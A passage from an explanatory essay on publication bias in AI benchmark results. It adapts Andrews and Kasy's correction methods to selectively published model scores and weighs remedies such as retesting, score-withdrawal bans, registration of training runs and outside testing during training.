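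Andrews and Kasy used this approach on 18 economics experiments that another team had systematically repeated. They estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The exact ratio is uncertain with so few studies, but they could firmly reject the hypothesis that both kinds of result were equally likely to be published. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with two before it. For 73 psychology studies, they estimated that results significant at the 5 percent level were over 100 times as likely to be published as those not significant even at the 10 percent level.

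The replications show only the relative chances of publication. If every chance were half as large, half as many studies would be published, but their results would have the same distribution. The method therefore can't show how many studies are missing.

Researchers can correct an average without that number. Suppose developers publish 60 strong models that average 70 points and four weak ones that average 50, and a weak model is a tenth as likely to be published as a strong one. The published average is 68.75. If developers publish every strong model, the four weak ones represent 40, and the average of all 100 models is 62. If they publish only half of the strong models and a twentieth of the weak ones, there are 200 models, but the average is still 62. The correction fails if weak models have no chance of publication, because then no published model can represent them.

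### What retesting AI models could supply

An independent laboratory could apply the same idea by retesting every model with a published score, using new questions of the same kind. If the new scores were lower on average, some of the original scores were probably lucky. Retesting could measure much of the false gain from picking the best of several variants, even if the developer never revealed how many it had tested.

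Retesting published models would tell us much less about abandoned models. A benchmark with 1,000 questions has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, while models can easily differ by 20 or 30. If a developer abandons a model that scored 45 when it had hoped for 70, chance explains almost none of the shortfall. The developer's published models would score nearly the same when retested, so the retests would give no sign of the abandoned one.

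*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives the general reason. It allows publication to depend on the true effect as well as on the measured result, for instance because researchers have seen other results that they don't report. Replications then can't show whether a type of study is rare or is common but seldom published. For AI, the published scores and their retests could be identical whether developers trained few weak models or trained many and abandoned most of them.

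Developers see many private results before deciding on a release, so this limit probably matters more for AI than for the economics experiments. Andrews and Kasy tested whether publication of those experiments also depended on the true effect and found no evidence that it did, but 18 studies are too few to rule it out.

The retests would also need to use the developer's original settings. Otherwise, a score difference caused by prompts or tools would look like luck in the published score. For this reason, Epoch AI's independent runs are of limited use for measuring luck. The retests would need to include new questions too, since a model that was lucky in the original questions would be lucky again on the same ones.

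Andrews and Kasy have a second method that needs no replications. It compares precise studies with imprecise ones, assuming that the true effects are typically the same size in both. If insignificant results tend to go missing, the imprecise studies that remain will report larger effects. For AI, researchers might check whether published scores beat a capability index's predictions by more on short benchmarks, where luck matters more, than on long ones. This would take little effort, but short and long benchmarks often test different skills, so the assumption is harder to defend.

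### Counts, retraction bans and registration

Several proposals would make developers or leaderboards supply the missing information directly.

| Proposal | Number of missing results | Their values | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the number of candidates | Yes | No | Leave some candidates out of the count |
| Forbid developers to withdraw scores | Yes, for tests on that leaderboard | Yes, for tests on that leaderboard | Do the first round of testing elsewhere |
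| Register evaluations beforehand | Yes | Only if developers must publish the results | Register after an unofficial trial |
| Let outsiders test during training | For the models they see | Yes, if they may publish | Give access to only some models |

Publishing the number of candidates is the easiest option and reveals the least. Yang and Chen suggest that a leaderboard ask developers for this number and for a record of how they fixed the set of candidates before seeing benchmark results. The leaderboard could then publish a sensitivity curve next to each claimed lead. They warn that a declared number doesn't prove the developer followed the protocol. The number also doesn't show how weak the losing candidates were, so it could help correct for luck but couldn't provide a value for delta.

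A ban on withdrawing scores would reveal how many scores would otherwise go unreported, and what they are. Singh and colleagues proposed such a ban, which would also cover private variants. They accept that private testing is useful because it lets the community try models in development while keeping them anonymous until release. Developers would presumably object to showing competitors a list of their failed variants. A leaderboard could partly address that objection by publishing the scores under neutral labels or after a delay.

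Developers could avoid such a ban by testing 27 variants in-house and submitting only the winner. The ban would still help somewhat, because the winner's public score would be a fresh measurement, largely free of the false gain. Yang and Chen similarly suggest choosing the model on one set of data and confirming its score on another. But the losing variants would remain missing from the average trend.

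Registration would happen earlier, with a developer recording each large training run and the tests planned for the model before anyone knew the results. In the 2017 version, Andrews and Kasy point out that registers of planned experiments let researchers know that unpublished studies exist, even without their results. In the terms used above for abandoned models, this restores the factor (1 − p)^(N − n) to the likelihood. The analyst then knows how many models are missing and can follow up on a random sample of them.

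McCaslin and colleagues include some elements of registration in their reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. A report should identify the exact model version and the number of runs, state what result would have disproved its conclusions, and say whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. The number of runs matters because a developer can pick the luckiest of several runs, just as it can pick the luckiest variant. But the standard applies only to reports that developers choose to write, so it doesn't cover an abandoned model with no report.

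To keep sensitive details secret, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then adds a statement to the public report. The same body could hold a confidential register of training runs, draw the follow-up sample and publish only the average. Competitors would learn little about any one model from an average over ten unnamed models from several companies. If a single company had trained most of the ten, the body might have to combine results from several years, which would make the trend less detailed.

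The extra work is a fair objection to registering everything. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies already write their reports on tight commercial schedules, with many teams testing under time pressure. A register restricted to training runs above some size would be manageable, but a developer could split its work into smaller runs to stay below the limit.

Outside groups could record a model's scores during training, before the developer knows whether it will release the model. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would allow this, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). If the testers may publish only with the developer's approval, the developer can still withhold the results for a model it later abandons.

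Most existing disclosure begins too late to cover abandoned models. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) link dangerous-capability tests to companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies have often published the results alongside commercial releases, so a model that never reaches the market may never get a report. A voluntary or legal reporting duty that applies only on release would leave the same gap. To cover abandoned models, the duty would have to apply from the start of a large training run.
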